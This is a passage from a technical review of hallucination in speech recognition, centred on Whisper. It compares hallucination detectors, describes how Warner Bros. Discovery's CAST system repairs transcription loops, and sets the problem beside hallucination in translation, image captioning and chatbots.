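F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It also depends on the base rate, the share of transcripts that contain an invention, because false alarms lower precision more when inventions are rare.

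Jasiński and colleagues compared detectors on the transcripts that large-v3 produced for HALAS. The test clips all last more than a second and contain at least three words. Judging by the published scores, about 15% of large-v3's transcripts of these clips contain invented text. The table combines their results with those of Barański and colleagues.

| Detector | Needs a reference transcript | F1 (%) |
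|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own three confidence scores | No | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge, without the reference | No | 32.8 |
| Text features, without the reference | No | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | Yes | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Yes | 41.6 |
| Decoder vector at the end of the text, one layer | No | 53.1 |
| Decoder vectors at the end of the text, three layers | No | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge, with known phrases and examples | Yes | 58.7 |
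| Decoder vectors for every token | No | 62.1 |
| Text features | Yes | 62.8 |
| Text features and decoder vectors for every token | Yes | 68.3 |

At a base rate of 15%, a detector that flagged every transcript would have an F1 of about 26%. The classifier trained on Whisper's own scores did slightly worse.

### Detectors that need the correct text

Researchers testing a recogniser have a reference transcript, which users of a finished product lack. With a reference, simple measures detect inventions fairly well. Jasiński and colleagues report how often each measure gives a transcript with an invention a worse score than one without, where 50% would be chance. BERTScore, which compares meanings, did so 82.3% of the time, the character error rate 81.9% and the word error rate 80.6%.

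Measures that need no reference were much weaker. Characters written per second of audio reached 68.2%, and a measure of repeated phrases reached only 50.3%, as might be expected when loops are so rare. Checking the transcript for known Whisper phrases gave 53.8%.

The language-model judges did poorly even though they could see the correct text. Using the instructions from *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, GPT-4o mini found 62.6% of the inventions, but only 30.1% of its flags were correct. It flagged about twice as many transcripts as the annotators had, which suggests that the hallucination rates in that paper may be too high for difficult recordings. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite weakness, finding only 35.7% of the inventions.

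This is partly because the judges apply a different definition. They are instructed to look for fabricated information, and an added "okay" hardly qualifies. Jasiński and colleagues improved the result by using a newer model and giving it a list of phrases Whisper tends to invent, along with ten examples from HALAS. Even so, their language-model judge found only 40% of single-word inventions, while the classifier based on text features found 67%.

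### Alarms from inside the decoder

Classifiers that use the decoder's vectors don't need a reference transcript. Barański and colleagues repeated the one-layer probe from *Beyond Transcription* and then combined three layers. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small network that processes the vectors for every token in order. They report an F1 of 65.5% in cross-validation, where each part of the data serves once as the test set, and 62.1% on the fixed test clips. The table uses the lower figure because the other detectors were tested on the same clips.

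On those clips, the detector had a recall of 66.7% and a precision of 58.1%. If 150 of 1,000 transcripts contained an invention, it would find 100 of them and wrongly flag 72 of the other 850. Adding the text features raises the F1 to 68.3%, mainly by cutting these false alarms to about 40. The number of inventions found hardly changes.

Invented text is much rarer in ordinary use. If only 10 of the 1,000 transcripts contained any and the detector were just as good, it would find about seven of them and also flag about 84 good transcripts, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be right. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because most ordinary speech is easier to transcribe than the clips in HALAS.

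The base rate also explains why the three-layer detector from Barański and colleagues scored higher on speech with added noise and silence from their group's earlier experiments. Its F1 was 77.3% on that speech and 56.1% on HALAS, which they take as a sign that HALAS is the harder test. The published scores imply that about 46% of the transcripts of the earlier speech contained inventions. At a base rate of 15%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, the F1 would have been about 58%.

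Jasiński and colleagues found that a text-based classifier, a language-model judge and the decoder-based detector all missed 12% of the inventions, nearly all of them single words such as "was" or "the". The decoder-based detector did best on clips longer than eight seconds, where it found 75% of the inventions. It requires access to the recogniser's internal vectors, which customers of online transcription services do not have. So far, the group has tested it only on Whisper.

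Confidence values may still be useful to a detector that looks at individual tokens. Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026), in *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, measured sudden drops in Whisper's confidence between neighbouring tokens. On FLEURS, a multilingual collection of read sentences, a classifier using these drops had an average precision of 0.64 and consistently beat their baseline. They describe hallucinations as local breaks in the text, whereas Jasiński and colleagues found that the decoder's vectors shift across the whole transcript. Both could be true, since a decoder might have low confidence when it stops following the audio and high confidence in the sentence it then invents.

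## Repairing loops in television captioning

CAST, Warner Bros. Discovery's captioning system, checks its transcripts for loops and tries to repair any it finds. The company has used it on unscripted programmes since late August 2026 (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, *CAST*, 2026). The system uses an unmodified copy of OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 for speech recognition, so all the protection against Whisper's failures comes from the surrounding program.

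### From the programme's sound to a caption

CAST first separates the voices from the music and sound effects. A voice activity detector then divides the recording into speech and non-speech. Many systems discard the non-speech at this point, but CAST runs the detector on it up to three more times, with more lenient settings each time, so later passes can catch quiet lines that the first one missed. The minimum speech length falls from 300 milliseconds in the first pass to 50 in the last.

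A test on 100 programmes (60 hours) left 27,241 stretches that no pass had accepted. CAST drops the very short and very long ones and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each of the others contains at least one intelligible word. Silero, a second voice activity detector, must also find at least a quarter of a second of speech. Mishra and colleagues tightened the instructions to Gemini and added the Silero check because Gemini's results had varied between runs for about 2% of the stretches.

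CAST then joins the surviving speech into segments and removes those that are not in English, because Whisper, when set to English, can turn foreign speech into plausible English. Gemini transcribes songs, and Whisper transcribes everything else with greedy decoding. If a segment starts within a fifth of a second of the previous one, Whisper also receives up to 80 words of the earlier text, so a loop could still spread from one segment to the next.

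The next step checks for truncation. An alignment program matches the transcript to the audio and measures the last word's duration. If the decoder stopped early, the aligner tends to stretch that word over the speech that follows. When the last word takes up more than 30% of the segment, CAST adds a little silence at the end and decodes the segment again. This check can't detect words missing from the middle of a segment.

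After the loop check, CAST gives each word its time in the programme. A human reviewer corrects the text, and other software labels the speakers and divides the words into captions.

### How the detector recognises a loop

The detector uses only the text. It searches for a single character that appears five or more times in a row, or a phrase of up to 15 words that appears at least six times in a row. The minimum of six keeps it from mistaking a speaker's real "no no no" for a loop.

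The detector treats a phrase as a candidate loop when it occurs in a run of at least six copies. A run of exactly six counts as a loop if it starts after the first 60% of the transcript. A longer run must also have at least eight copies, start after the first fifth of the transcript, or make up at least 70% of the words.

These rules catch some loops that Whisper's own compression check misses. The window in the earlier made-up example passed that check although it ended with eight copies of a short phrase, but CAST's detector would flag it. The detector would still miss a phrase written five times, a repeated passage of more than 15 words, or a loop in which each copy differs slightly from the last.

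The loop detector can also flag real repetition. Mishra and colleagues instruct Gemini to write out every line of a chorus each time the singer performs it, but the lyrics then go through the detector. A line sung eight times in a row would look like a loop.

### Decoding again, then splitting

When the detector flags a segment, CAST returns to the original audio instead of deleting the repeated text:

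1. It decodes the whole segment again with Whisper's retries at rising temperature, which the first attempt does not use.
2. If the loop remains, it estimates where the loop began, splits the audio there and decodes the two parts separately. If either part still loops, it tries other split points, moving back from the end one second at a time, and accepts the first split that gives two clean parts.
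3. If only the last second still loops, it keeps the clean text before it.
4. If nothing works, it keeps the original transcript, loop included.

Suppose a 20-second segment starts to loop about 12 seconds in. CAST first decodes 0 to 12 seconds and 12 to 20 seconds separately. If that fails, it tries splitting at 19 seconds, then 18, and so on. Splitting can help because the decoder starts the second part without any copies of the repeated phrase to continue. The fourth rule means a failed repair never deletes words the speaker said.

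In the test, the detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments (0.61%), a little less than one per hour of audio. Re-decoding produced text that passed the detector for 37 of them. The other 18 went to the split search, and three of them kept their original text. The remaining 15 presumably ended with a successful split or a clean beginning, so CAST removed the detectable loop from as many as 52 segments.

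A transcript can pass the detector and still be wrong. For example, a new attempt passes even if it skips half the speech or shortens a real chorus. Kuang and colleagues compared their repaired transcripts with what people had said and found that fewer than a third were faithful. Mishra and colleagues report no such comparison for the 55 segments.

The search can also be slow. The 18 searches tried 156 split points in total, with a median of seven per search. One 95-second segment needed 29, and because each attempt decodes the whole segment again, Whisper processed about 46 minutes of audio to repair it.

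Rare loops are still worth repairing because each one can add many words. In a test of a Malaysian version of Whisper on real speech, Zolkepli found that leaving out the roughly 1% of clips with long repetitions lowered the word error rate from 60.7% to 33.9%. The reference captions in CAST's test contained 569,651 words, so if each of the 55 loops had added 100 words, the word error rate would have risen by almost one percentage point. The final rate was only 5.36%.

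WhisperX, the system that CAST replaced, had a rate of 6.99% on the same programmes. Most of the improvement came from fewer missing words, which fell from 28.8 to 19.1 per thousand, while inserted words fell from 19.1 to 17.4. Professional captioners corrected 35 of the programmes without knowing which system had produced the text. They needed 222 minutes per hour of programme with CAST and 254 with WhisperX, and correcting CAST's text was faster for every programme.

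Mishra and colleagues did not test CAST with the loop repair or the repeated speech detection switched off, so they cannot say how much either contributed. On public recordings of interviews, earnings calls and podcasts, CAST again missed fewer words than WhisperX but inserted three to seven more per thousand, and its word error rate was only 0.2 to 0.6 points lower. More lenient speech detection recovers faint speech, but it also gives Whisper more audio where it can invent text.

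### What voice activity detection removes

A strict voice activity detector prevents many loops and inventions because Whisper never receives the silence that triggers them. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, removing non-speech with Silero prevented most of the errors caused by added sounds, whereas WebRTC, an older detector, lowered the word error rate only from 104.8% to 68.3%. The speakers in that test were reading aloud at normal volume, so the results don't show how Silero affects quieter voices.

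Mansoor and colleagues tested this on dictation by running Whisper large-v3 in two ways on the same recordings. In one, they used Silero only to choose where to cut the audio, and passed all of it to Whisper. In the other, they also used Silero to discard whatever it classified as silence. On 16 whispered messages from one speaker, the word error rate was 10.1% when Whisper received everything and 51.4% when Silero discarded audio. The share of missing words rose from 1.8% to 44.6%.

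They repeated the test with 107 speakers who whispered a well-known passage, and with another detector, TEN. The table gives word error rates in per cent, except in the last column.

| Audio sent to Whisper | Quiet room, normal voice | Whispered, one speaker | Whispered, 107 speakers | Clips without speech that produced text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8.3 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only what Silero accepts | 8.0 | 51.4 | 38.3 | 0 of 10 |
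| Only what TEN accepts | 7.2 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 2 of 10 |

Silero slightly lowered the error rate on normal speech and removed all the invented text from silence, so a developer who tested only those two would choose it. The damage appears only with whispering, in which the vocal cords do not vibrate. Silero classified 37% of the whispered audio as speech, and TEN 79%. A more lenient threshold of 0.2 helped Silero little, and the error rate on the whispered messages was still 41.1%.

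TEN lost far less speech, but it let through enough noise for Whisper to write text on two of the ten clips without speech. That is a small sample. TEN also accepted more background talk than Silero, which could matter in a busy office.

Such losses are easy to mistake for a weakness of the model. In the same study, Qwen3-ASR at first omitted 32.2% of the whispered words, but 5.7% after Mansoor and colleagues relaxed the speech detection in their own installation.

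CAST's repeated passes reduce this risk, but Silero still makes the final check. If the main detector rejects a whispered line four times, Silero will often reject it too. Mishra and colleagues do not report separate results for whispered speech.

### Limits on length and repetition

Developers can also restrict the decoder while it writes, most simply by limiting the number of tokens. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, the impaired-speech study mentioned earlier, used a token limit scaled to each clip's duration, a ban on repeated three-token sequences and beam search. These settings cut the character error rate of Whisper small by 26 points, from 103.57%. For the speaker with the worst results, the rate fell from 308% to 135%. The study changed all three settings together, so their separate effects are unknown.

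A single low limit on tokens would have reduced the extra text but caused missing text in long clips. Suppose people speak at four tokens a second and the limit is 30 tokens. A clip of average length, 2.4 seconds, needs about 10 tokens, so a loop can add at most 20. But the longest clip in the collection used to measure those error rates lasts 18.3 seconds and needs about 73, so its transcript would lose more than half of the speech. A limit of eight tokens a second would allow 19 tokens for the average clip and 146 for the longest.

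Even a well-chosen length limit only shortens a loop. The decoder can reach the limit while still repeating itself, which leaves a transcript that contains a loop and is missing the rest of the speech. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) reports this effect in a system that compares two voice recordings and writes a report on whether the speaker is the same. Loops sometimes used up the allowed length before the report reached its conclusion. Adding a mild repetition penalty and a ban on repeated four-token sequences cut the share of undecided cases from 6.0% to 0.5%.

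The ban also blocked some legitimate repetition of voice feature names in the reports. The score for how well the evidence supported the reports fell from 0.740 to 0.678, and the developers settled for a looser ban on six-token sequences.

A three-token ban, which allows each sequence of three tokens only once in a transcript, also blocks legitimate repetition. If each "no" is one token and a speaker says it eight times in a row, the transcript can include at most three, because a fourth would repeat the sequence "no no no". If someone says "thank you very much" at the start and end of a 30-second window, the decoder cannot write "very" after the second "thank you" and must choose another word or stop. Such cases are rare in 2.4-second clips.

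A repetition penalty is gentler, since it only lowers the scores of recent words. But it can also make a system fall silent, as *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) explains for models that hold spoken conversations. The penalty lowers the total probability of words, so the tokens for silence become relatively more probable.

In a speech recogniser, a repetition penalty would favour the end token in the same way. Suppose a speaker says "no" three times and the decoder has written it twice. If "no" now has a score of 4 and the end token a score of 3, greedy decoding without a penalty would correctly write the third "no". A typical penalty divides the positive scores of tokens already written by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.5, the score for "no" falls to about 2.7, and the transcript ends one word early.

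The conversation researchers correct for this by raising the scores of all words equally until their total probability is the same as before the penalty. In the example, if "no" is the only plausible word, this restores nearly all of its score. Silence tokens could still dominate for long periods, so the researchers also gradually lower the score of the main silence token when neither side has spoken for a while. Their results come from conversation models, and nobody has shown that the same correction works in a recogniser. Zolkepli has planned a comparison of 34 decoding settings for Whisper, including repetition penalties, but has not run it.

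Training may avoid the trade-off. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 on data that included 2,514 clips of repeated speech, each transcribed with the exact number of repetitions. None of the 66 resulting models deleted the speech in more than 0.6% of test clips with repetition, whereas the Malaysian version of large-v3-turbo had done so in 58%.

CAST lets the decoder run unrestricted on the first attempt and intervenes only in the few segments its detector flags. It leaves shorter real repetitions alone.

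### Inventions that do not repeat

A loop detector like CAST's cannot catch a fluent invented sentence that occurs only once, such as "Thank you for watching" over closing music. These inventions are the more common problem, since most of the text Whisper invented in the Krakow group's tests on non-speech audio did not loop. CAST can keep much of the non-speech audio from reaching Whisper, but its lenient speech detection lets some through, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the system invents words.

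The retries draw tokens at random, so a repair may replace a loop with a fluent invented sentence. The detector would then find no repetition, and CAST would count the segment as repaired.

Checking the text against the audio could catch some of these cases. The Krakow group suggests aligning a suspicious phrase with the recording and looking for sounds with low probabilities or implausible durations. CAST already aligns its final transcript, but uses the result only to time the words. The learned detectors described earlier are another option, though they would raise many false alarms on ordinary speech.

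Mishra and colleagues accept some extra words in exchange for fewer missing ones, because an editor has to listen to the programme to recover a missing word but can delete an extra one on sight. This holds for loops, but not for plausible invented sentences, which an editor can recognise only by listening.

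## Comparison with translation, image captioning and chatbots

Other systems that write text token by token also produce fluent passages with no support in their input, but these are often harder to check than a speech transcript, which an editor can compare with the recording. A reader must know both languages to check a translation, and a chatbot's answer may have no source in the conversation. These differences affect what counts as an error and which remedies work in each field.

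### One extra word in a translation

Machine translation is the closest comparison, because speech recognisers took their attention decoder from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes similar failures in translation: output unrelated to the source, repetitions that are not in the source ("over-translation"), and words that the decoder skips ("under-translation").

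Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, called translations "completely untethered from the source material" "hallucinations" and found a way to provoke them. According to *Hallucination*, a web page that explains their method, the researchers took German sentences that their system translated well into English, inserted one extra token into each and translated them again. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the old one. Some of the new translations were fluent but unrelated to the source, some looped, some stayed largely in German, and some jumped to the end of the sentence.

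The researchers could make 73% of the test sentences fail with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. They could insert any of more than 300 tokens at several positions, so these figures measure how many sentences fail after at least one such insertion, not how often a stray word causes a failure. The best remedy was to add a second copy of every training sentence with an extra token in it, but this worked mainly against the kinds of insertion used in training.

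In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) linked hallucinations to memorisation. They trained ten German-English systems on different parts of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs. A pair counted as memorised if systems that had trained on it translated it much better than systems that had not. One of the most memorised pairs was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

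In one machine translation study, researchers put each of 30 common tokens in front of the 100 sentences the model had memorised most and 100 others. At least one token caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the others. The gap was much smaller, eight against four, when they measured memorisation by counting only exact matches with the correct translation.

*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that a hallucinating decoder keeps attending to the same few source words as the translation grows. In speech recognition, attention that stays in one place should be an even clearer sign of hallucination, because the decoder has to keep moving forward through the audio.

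### Training on the correct text so far

As Chorowski and Jaitly point out, a decoder is trained to continue from the correct text so far, but in use it continues from its own output. The same is true in translation, where researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested whether it contributes to hallucination in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*.

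Researchers trained German-English translation systems on medical texts and had two native German speakers judge the output. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1–2% on medical texts and 33–35% on texts about computing and law, film subtitles and the Koran. One system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." A Koran verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which reads like a warning from a medicine leaflet. The sign-offs that Whisper produces when the audio is silent also come from the kind of text its decoder was trained on.

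Wang and Sennrich then compared the probabilities a system assigned to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, so the probabilities do little to steer a decoder back to the source after a bad start.

Their remedy, minimum risk training, has the system write several candidate translations itself and minimises

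R = Σ P(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum runs over candidate translations ỹ of a source sentence x, and Δ measures how much each differs from the correct translation y. The decoder therefore learns from text it generated. The hallucination rate on unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one setup and from 33% to 26% in another.

Part of this fall may only reflect errors changing category, because a translation that is not fluent cannot count as a hallucination. After the new training, the verse became "Do not apply to dleugner", where "dleugner" is a garbled form of the German word for "deniers", and the evaluators judged this less fluent. But the translations also moved closer to the correct ones on average, so some of the gain is real.

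With ordinary training, wider beams increased hallucination. In the second setup, the system hallucinated on 27% of sentences with greedy decoding, 33% with a beam of four and 39% with a beam of 50. The Krakow group also found that Whisper tended to hallucinate more with wider beams on audio without speech.

### Faulty pairs in the training data

Raunak and colleagues also added 21,000 mismatched pairs to their training data, in the same four patterns that Frieske and Shi later used for speech. The table compares the effects, and its translation results are for 21 German sentences.

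| Added pairs | Effect on translation | Effect on speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Different sources, each with a different wrong text | 7 of 21 hallucinated, none looped | More invented sentences when noise comes first |
| Different sources, all with a few repeated texts | 9 of 21 hallucinated, 8 by copying a training text | Copies of the repeated texts |
| Repeated sources, each time with a different wrong text | 16 of 21 looped | Little change |
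| A few wrong pairs, repeated many times | The wrong translations learned by heart | Loops |

The first two rows agree well. The third probably differs because the systems were tested differently. Raunak and colleagues tested the system on sentences that each had a thousand different translations in its training data, whereas Frieske and Shi tested their recognisers on ordinary speech. It remains unclear why a few repeated pairs made a recogniser loop.

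None of this was visible in ordinary testing. On a standard test set, the four faulty systems scored between 33.3 and 34.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a correct translation, and the system without faulty pairs scored 33.7.

Faults can also become more common when one system is trained on another's output. Raunak and colleagues had their systems translate the 160,000 training sentences again and searched automatically for likely hallucinations. They found 41 in the original translations, 120 in the output of the system trained without faulty pairs, and 688 in the output of the system trained on a few repeated texts. Speech developers run the same risk when they train on other recognisers' transcripts.

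### The most probable translation is often empty

Beam search examines only a tiny share of the possible outputs, so it may miss the decoder's most probable transcript or translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable translation. It first runs beam search and uses the resulting score as a threshold. It then explores the possible translations, dropping a partial one once its score falls below the threshold, because adding tokens can only lower the score. Whenever it finds a better finished translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's score.

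In one translation system, the most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, so its top-ranked output was an immediate end token. Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. These misses improved the translations, with a BLEU score of 30.3 for beam search and 2.1 for exact search. In a larger and better system, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences. In the smaller system, it was almost always the most probable for sentences of more than 40 tokens.

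At its most extreme, length bias makes an empty output score higher than a correct one, as Chorowski and Jaitly had seen in speech recognition. In translation, Stahlberg and Byrne excluded every output shorter than a quarter of the source, but many of the most probable remaining translations were still only 30–50% of the source's length. Dividing each translation's score by its length corrected this, but exact search still did slightly worse than beam search on the same sentences.

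Developers of translation systems can rule out empty output, because a real sentence always has a translation. This doesn't work for speech recognition, where the correct transcript of silence is empty.

### Objects that are not in the picture

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) measured how often image captioning systems name objects that are not in the picture. They used photographs in which people had labelled 80 kinds of object and written several captions for each one. They counted a hallucination when a system named one of the 80 kinds and it appeared in neither the labels nor the human captions. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucination.

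To trace the errors, the researchers trained one model to name objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the caption so far. One captioning system produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture that had no fork. The picture model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Systems that invented more objects tended to make errors that the language model would have predicted. Similarly, a language prior can override the audio in speech recognition.

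The usual scores did not reliably penalise these errors. One system captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone and invented a bench for her to sit on. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54. Training systems to maximise CIDEr raised the hallucination rate in three of the five designs the researchers compared. In the worst case, the rate rose from 8.4% to 13.6% while the CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2.

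Beam search mostly reduced hallucination in captioning, unlike in translation. Rohrbach and colleagues did not count missing objects, since a caption need not mention everything in the image. A captioning system that is unsure about a bench can leave it out and still write a correct caption, whereas a speech recogniser that leaves out a spoken word has made an error.

### Why chatbots guess

Chatbots often get questions whose answers are not in their input. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining and to how developers score the finished models.

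The argument about pretraining compares writing a statement with judging one. A language model can act as a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 errⱼ − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and errⱼ is the share of statements it misclassifies as valid or wrong when half are valid and half are random errors. V and E are the sets of valid and wrong statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which is normally small after pretraining. If a person's birthday is not in the training text, the model can classify dates no better than chance, so errⱼ is about 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V| / |E| is close to zero, and a model that gives a date will almost always be wrong.

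If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a pretrained model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for such an answer, so guessing could only help a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On this test, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the scores per 100 questions would be −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

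In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers tested a simple safeguard on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the safeguard would lower their scores in a ranking by accuracy.

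"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and declining to answer earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points.

Current models do not follow such rules well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty rose, until their average scores turned negative. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with that line in place made almost no difference.

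These tests used models trained mostly for other scores, so they do not refute the claim that different scoring would change how developers train. Moon trained one model on examples with stated thresholds, but the model still did not follow new thresholds consistently. Applying a threshold outside the model, to a corrected estimate of its confidence, worked better on the questions used to set the correction. When the correction was learned on one set of questions and applied to another, this method did worse than the added line at a threshold of 0.75. Whisper's fixed thresholds for confidence and silence are also applied outside the model, and how well they work also depends on the material.

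### What the input settles

The four tasks differ in how far the input determines the output.

| | Speech recognition | Translation | Image captioning | Chatbot questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the full answer in the input? | Yes, where the speech is audible | The meaning is, the wording is not | Yes, but not the choice of what to mention | Often not |
| Must the output follow the input's order? | Yes | Only loosely | No | No |
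| Is there a natural length? | Yes, set by the words spoken | Roughly that of the source | No, though usually a sentence | No |
| Who can check it? | Anyone who can hear the recording and knows the language | Someone who reads both languages | Anyone who can see the picture | Someone with another source |
| What is a correct abstention? | An empty transcript for silence, a mark for inaudible speech | A mark for an unreadable passage | Leaving out the doubtful object | "I don't know" |

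The argument about birthdays therefore explains little about speech recognition. A recogniser can transcribe a sentence it has never met before, although the sound may not make the spelling of a rare name clear. A model can still give a wrong output when the answer is in the input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. That error is more like a recogniser miscounting the words in "no, no, no" than a model inventing a birthday.

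A transcript follows the order of the audio, and the audio's duration limits its length. Speech developers can therefore use checks that are unavailable for translation, image captioning and chatbots, such as CTC scoring and limits on the number of words per second. Translation allows a looser check on length, but a chatbot's answer to an open question can't be checked by either order or length.

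The argument about scoring applies to speech recognition almost unchanged. Suppose one word in a recording is inaudible. If the recogniser leaves it out, the word error rate counts one deletion. A mark such as "[inaudible]" also counts as one error, whether the scoring program treats it as a wrong word or ignores it. A wrong guess counts as one substitution, and a correct guess adds no error. Guessing therefore never gives a worse score than omitting or marking the word, however small the chance of being right.

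Koudounas and colleagues' lexical score is stricter about guesses. It gives a missing word a weight of 0.2 and a wrong word 0.3, so a guess improves the score on average only if its chance of being right exceeds one in three, which is in effect the threshold t. During silence, even the ordinary word error rate penalises guessing, because each invented word counts as an insertion. But test recordings cut closely around the speech contain little silence, so this penalty rarely applies.

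Difficult recordings often contain inaudible speech, as the annotators of the HALAS earnings calls found. A human transcriber would mark the inaudible passage, but Whisper's no-speech token applies to a whole window. A recogniser can also abstain too much, as the Malaysian version of Whisper did on clips of repeated speech.

### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree on which of these errors to call hallucinations. Agarwal and colleagues counted loops, text left in the source language and jumps to the end of the sentence. Raunak and colleagues counted loops but not shortened or untranslated output. Frieske and Shi quote an earlier survey's broader definition of hallucination as content "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Taken literally, this would include most mishearings.

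Some speech researchers use the phonetic test used for HALAS, and others use tests of meaning. A test of meaning can classify the same error in two ways. For example, the instructions in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* class a significant change of meaning as hallucination and a substitution of similar-sounding words as an ordinary error, and "white rice" for "white lice" fits both descriptions. The phonetic test classes this error as a mishearing, but someone has to listen to the recording to apply the test, whereas a language model can judge meaning from two texts.

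The phonetic test does not work for chatbots, because there is no recording to compare their answers with. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. By that definition, a fluent mishearing would be a hallucination, but a string of "ay ay ay" would not.

Other objections concern the medical metaphor. A human hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, and these systems perceive nothing. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, argue that the term can stigmatise people who hallucinate, and they prefer "AI misinformation". Their term suits a chatbot's false claim better than an "okay" wrongly added to the transcript of an earnings call.

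Another candidate is "confabulation", the medical term for inventing memories without meaning to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a more precise metaphor could improve understanding of these systems. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* recommends "confabulation" for chatbots but calls "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognisers, because they turn a sound signal into text. Yet a decoder that fills a pause with a plausible sentence also resembles a person filling a gap in memory.

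"Confabulation" also has a competing technical meaning. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* uses it for incorrect output that changes unpredictably when the same system processes the same input again. That definition would cover most of the invented sentences that Koenecke and colleagues found by running Whisper twice, but not a "thank you for watching" that appears over the same silence every time.
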